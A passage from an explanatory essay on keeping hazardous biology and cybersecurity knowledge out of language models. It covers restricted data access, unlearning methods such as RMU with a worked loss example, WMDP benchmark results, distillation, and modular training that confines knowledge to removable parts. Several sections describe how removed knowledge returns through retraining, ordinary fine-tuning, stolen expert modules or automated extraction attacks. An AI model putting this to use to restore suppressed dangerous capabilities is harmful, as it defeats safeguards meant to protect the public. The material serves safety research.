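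This approach suits new data much better than old. Thousands of laboratories already have copies of the viral sequences in public databases, and restricting access now would not remove those copies. But a laboratory that has just measured the effects of 10,000 mutations can decide who sees the results before anyone else has a copy. Such measurements are also harder to replace than text, because anyone without access would have to repeat the experiments.

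The restricted class of data would have to be broad to be effective. Wei and colleagues found that a model can learn about an excluded virus from its close relatives, so a rule that restricted data on one species but not its relatives would achieve little. A list of named pathogens would also miss new ones, as the European export list missed H7N9 bird flu. But broader rules would cover more of the data that vaccine developers use.

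Access controls would also slow down people who need data quickly. During an outbreak, a public-health laboratory in a poor country may have to understand a new variant within days, and it may have no history with the committee that approves access. A tiered system could open the data automatically in an emergency, but that is also when the most people would copy it.

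## Unlearning, or removing knowledge after training

A developer that finds after training that its model contains too much information about viruses can train a replacement on filtered data or try unlearning, which takes only a short period of extra training. Unlearning is usually far cheaper, but it is hard to tell whether it has worked.

### Three results that look alike

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that the World Health Organization began in 1948, and then asks it whether the year was 1948 or 1949. The model could be in any of three states:

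- It knows the answer but declines to state it. Refusal training has this effect.
- It guesses, because unlearning has disrupted its access to the answer. The fact is suppressed but still in the weights.
- It guesses, because nothing in the weights points to 1948 any more.

A refusal is usually easy to recognise in a conversation, but the two kinds of guess look the same. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning in AI agents, methods that intervene while the model is running, without changing its weights, may also suppress an answer without removing the underlying knowledge.

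*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal as I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning process, Y is the correct answer and I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The paper's example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. The definition only works for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

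One standard for unlearning compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the material. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) uses a stricter standard, which requires that the model cannot infer the removed fact from what it still knows. Even a model trained on perfectly filtered data could fail that test.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may not require removing information completely if it is hard enough to reach. Suppressing it may be enough when customers can only send questions to a company's server, but this offers much less protection when people can download the weights and retrain them.

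### Representation misdirection

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), along with the test that O'Brien and colleagues later used on their filtered models. Each layer of a model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU disrupts these activations when the text is hazardous.

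RMU trains the model to make this total, called the loss, as small as possible:

loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

- **Forget loss** is the average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of hazardous text. Here h(t) is the model's current activations at one chosen layer, u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout, and c sets how far to push. This term drives the activations towards a meaningless point.
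- **Retain loss** is the average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens of ordinary text, where h₀(t) is the activations of the original model. This term penalises any change in how the model processes harmless material.

The number α sets how much the retain loss counts. Real activations have thousands of numbers per token, but two are enough to show the trade-off. Let u be (0.6, 0.8) and c be 10, so the meaningless point is (6, 8). A hazardous token starts at (1, 2), which gives a forget loss of 5² + 6² = 61. A change to the weights moves it to (5, 7) and cuts the forget loss to 2, but the same change moves an ordinary token from (3, 1) to (3, 2), for a retain loss of 1. If α is 10, the total falls from 61 to 12, so the change is worthwhile. If α is 100, the total rises to 102, and training has to find a change that moves ordinary tokens less.

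Li and colleagues used biology papers and software documents as the hazardous text and Wikipedia articles as the ordinary text. They changed the weights in only three layers. The later layers are unchanged, but they receive activations they cannot process, so the model may produce gibberish.

### The WMDP scores and the export-control review

The WMDP release that Li and colleagues describe had 4,157 multiple-choice questions. The version in *ICCU* (2026), a later unlearning paper, has 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. Guessing would give 25%. MMLU is an exam covering 57 academic and professional subjects.

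| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Overall MMLU scores changed little, but losses were larger in subjects close to the removed material. Zephyr-7B's scores fell sharply on introductory virology and computer security, which defenders also need to know.

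The low biology scores may also reflect disruption more than ignorance. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest answer every time was enough to score 46%. A model that lacked only the biology could still do this, yet all three models scored well below 46%.

In their checks, Li and colleagues could not recover the knowledge by reading the model's activations. An automated attack that extracted an answer from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps failed on the unlearned version after 2,500 steps, though they tried only one question from each subject. They conceded that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it. They also excluded retraining from the risks they considered, because a company that hosts its own model can apply unlearning just before customers use it.

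A public set of questions about weapons could itself contain export-controlled information. Li and colleagues therefore wrote questions about precursors to dangerous work, its components, or closely related subjects, and discarded any that an expert considered sensitive. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question. Outside lawyers then helped assess the release under the ITAR and the EAR. Much of the biology was already in published papers, which both sets of rules mostly exempt, so the main thing the questions added was the choice of which facts to include.

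Li and colleagues kept the 122 sensitive biology questions removed in the review as a private test. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. This suggests the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the more dangerous ones, at least for measuring what a model answers.

### How much knowledge came back

Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearned facts were still in the weights. They divided the facts into unrelated groups, retrained the model on some groups and tested it on another. Since knowing one group should not help with the others, any recovery had to come from knowledge still in the weights. After retraining on only 628 questions, the model regained at least 88% of its original accuracy on facts learned in ordinary training. This held for every unlearning method tested, including RMU. In one experiment they applied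 RMU so strongly that the model's general accuracy fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the forgotten facts.

Deeb and Roger got a different result with invented facts. They taught a model random birthdays and then made it unlearn them. For two of the three unlearning methods, the test recovered less than 35%. Researchers who test unlearning only on newly added facts may therefore overestimate how well it works. Low recovery does not prove that a method removed the facts, because a model might hide each one separately. The test also cannot measure skills such as programming, which do not divide into unrelated pieces.

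Knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied nine unlearning methods to three recent open-weight models, then gave the models ordinary instruction-following training on 250 million tokens, with life-science material removed. In the models treated with RMU, one of the nine methods, this training restored between 64% and 97% of the lost biology score and between 37% and 67% of the lost cybersecurity score, depending on the model. A hospital that adapts an unlearned model to summarise its records could restore some of the hazardous knowledge without noticing.

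Developers can make unlearning harder to reverse, but the model may lose other abilities. *SAUL* (2026) compares several methods on Zephyr-7B, each tuned to lower its WMDP score to about the level of guessing. With one method designed to resist relearning, the model scored 41% on MMLU, compared with about 58% for the original in Li and colleagues' tests.

Rathi and Radford, who worked on filtering individual tokens, say that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a trained model has it. Researchers have responded by moving the useful knowledge into a new model or by planning for removal before training.

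### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer can use distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers, to produce a model that lacks some of the original's abilities. A competitor can use the same method to copy a model's abilities.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model can appear to have unlearned something perfectly and still retain the knowledge. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then adjusted the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched those of the English-only model, even on Korean text. When they later trained both models on Korean, the adjusted model learned it much faster than the English-only model.

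A model trained from scratch to imitate the same English-only outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model itself. Knowledge that does not affect a model's outputs apparently does not pass to a model trained on them. A developer can therefore suppress the hazardous knowledge with ordinary unlearning, train a new model on the resulting model's outputs, and discard the original.

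Training the imitator from scratch takes a lot of computing. As a compromise, Lee and colleagues partly scrambled the unlearned model's weights with random noise and then repaired the model by distillation. More noise makes the knowledge harder to recover but requires more repair. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much computing. The saving is modest, but the developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data, whereas a filter has to classify all of it.

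Those results came from small models that had learned Korean or arithmetic. On WMDP, with a model of about two billion weights, the method slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to limited computing power, since their distillation used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. Distillation is most attractive for a developer that already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one, because unlearning first adds little work.

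### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A developer can also decide in advance where the model will store hazardous knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of a network for biology and trained it on Wikipedia:

1. When an article carried the label "biology", training changed only the reserved part.
2. For a sample of other articles, they switched the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learned to work without it.
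3. The remaining articles could change the whole network.
4. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

This design can tolerate labelling mistakes that would defeat a filter. Once the reserved part has specialised in biology, even an unlabelled biology article mostly changes that part. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a model trained on English and Spanish. When 40% of the Spanish text had no label, the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about 2% of that unlabelled text.

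Restoring the Wikipedia model's knowledge of biology to its normal level took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for a model trained with a strict filter, compared with 13 million after RMU. The design used about 5–6% more computing to reach the same general performance. The model had only 254 million weights, too few to test dangerous abilities directly, so the experiment measured how well it predicted biology text.

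Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion weights. They gave one model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. A model with a module switched off performed much like one trained on filtered data, and this held as the models grew. One training run could therefore produce five versions of a model, where filtering would need five runs. A hospital laboratory could have the virology module without the others. This is a finer distinction than the one between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share all their knowledge.

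When Roland and colleagues also removed half the labels, the filtered models predicted the excluded subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had received 85% of its training. The modular model predicted them as well as an unfiltered model that had received 60%. The researchers do not know how later training, such as teaching the model to hold a conversation, would affect the separation. They also warn that it may be impossible to separate a dangerous capability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

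Researchers have used this kind of training on larger models, but to remove unwanted behaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments on models with up to 32 billion weights.

Jin and colleagues developed a way to add removable parts to a trained model. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. They added eight experts to every layer and trained the model to handle hazardous text in them. Then they removed those experts and used RMU to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remained. The table compares biology scores on WMDP.

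| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 37.4% | 29.2% |
| RMU alone, then ordinary training | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |
| Experts cut out, before RMU | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Experts cut out, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Ordinary training before the final cut | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Ordinary training after the cut | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

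Jin and colleagues emphasise the second-last row, where the developer puts the experts back, trains the complete model and cuts them out again before release. Someone who downloads the released model has only the cut version, so the last row is a better guide to what happens after release. On Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, ordinary training returned the score almost exactly to its level before RMU. The training seems to have undone RMU's suppression but not the loss from the cut, which was about a third of the original score above guessing. Someone who deliberately retrained the model on biology would probably recover more.

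The removed experts also need to be protected, because anyone who stole them could restore nearly all the knowledge to a public copy of the matching model. Putting them back raised Qwen3.5's score from 32.4% to 80.8%.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Even complete removal of a fact may not be enough if the model can work it out again. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Anna is Ben's aunt, and the model still knows three things:

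1. Ben's mother is Clara.
2. Clara's father is David.
3. Anna is David's daughter.

Facts 2 and 3 make Anna and Clara sisters, or at least half-sisters, and fact 1 then makes Anna Ben's aunt. The developer therefore has to remove at least one of these three facts in addition to the secret itself. If it removes fact 2 but the model also retains the fact that Clara's brother is David's son, the model can probably infer fact 2 again, and the developer has to keep searching for facts to remove.

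*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) treats family relations as logical rules of this kind, and shows that different sets of deletions can block the same conclusion. The developer would prefer the set that removes as little useful knowledge as possible. A computer can list the possible sets for a family of five, but nobody has a complete list of the scientific facts a model knows or the ways it can combine them. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests models with six patterns of reasoning, including simple ones such as "if p is true then q is true, and p is true, so q is true".

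A dangerous laboratory result might follow from a standard technique, the general properties of a family of viruses and one unusual measurement. Removing the measurement from a model would do little harm, but the other two are in textbooks, and removing them would make the model less useful to every biologist. Officials face the same problem when unclassified facts become sensitive in combination, but they can classify the combination and leave the separate facts public. A developer has no way to make a model keep all three facts and lose the ability to connect them.

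*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) describes a test of how far reasoning can make up for missing knowledge. Researchers made three models unlearn 20 well-known algorithms and then gave them problems that needed those algorithms. Between them, the models recovered 11 of the 20 without hints, and hints raised the success rate. The researchers acknowledge that unlearning may not have removed everything, so some of these recoveries may have been memory rather than invention.

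### Replacing a model and reclassifying a document

Unlearning after release resembles an agency's attempt to make a public document secret again. The executive order on classification allows this only if officials can recover the document, and they could not find and replace every copy of a newspaper page.

A company that hosts its own model can replace every copy with the unlearned version, so that all later questions go to the new weights. Customers keep the answers they already have, and so does anyone who has trained another model on them. The company can restore the original if unlearning has damaged something important. It can also keep the original available to approved customers, as Li and colleagues suggested for security professionals and virologists.

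Reclassification has legal force that unlearning lacks. Once an agency reclassifies a report, officials with security clearances must treat their copies as secret, wherever they keep them. A company that removes a paper's contents from its own model places no duty on anyone else, and the paper is still available in libraries.

A developer that releases a model's weights loses its one advantage over the government, because it can't change the copies people have already downloaded. If Moonshot released a new version of Kimi K3.1 Pro with less hacking ability, people could go on using and sharing the old one. The new version might also draw attention to the old one by showing which abilities the company now considered dangerous, much as the government's lawsuit confirmed that Morland's account of the hydrogen bomb was right. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to finish unlearning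 before the first release, and the removed knowledge has to stay removed when other people retrain the model.
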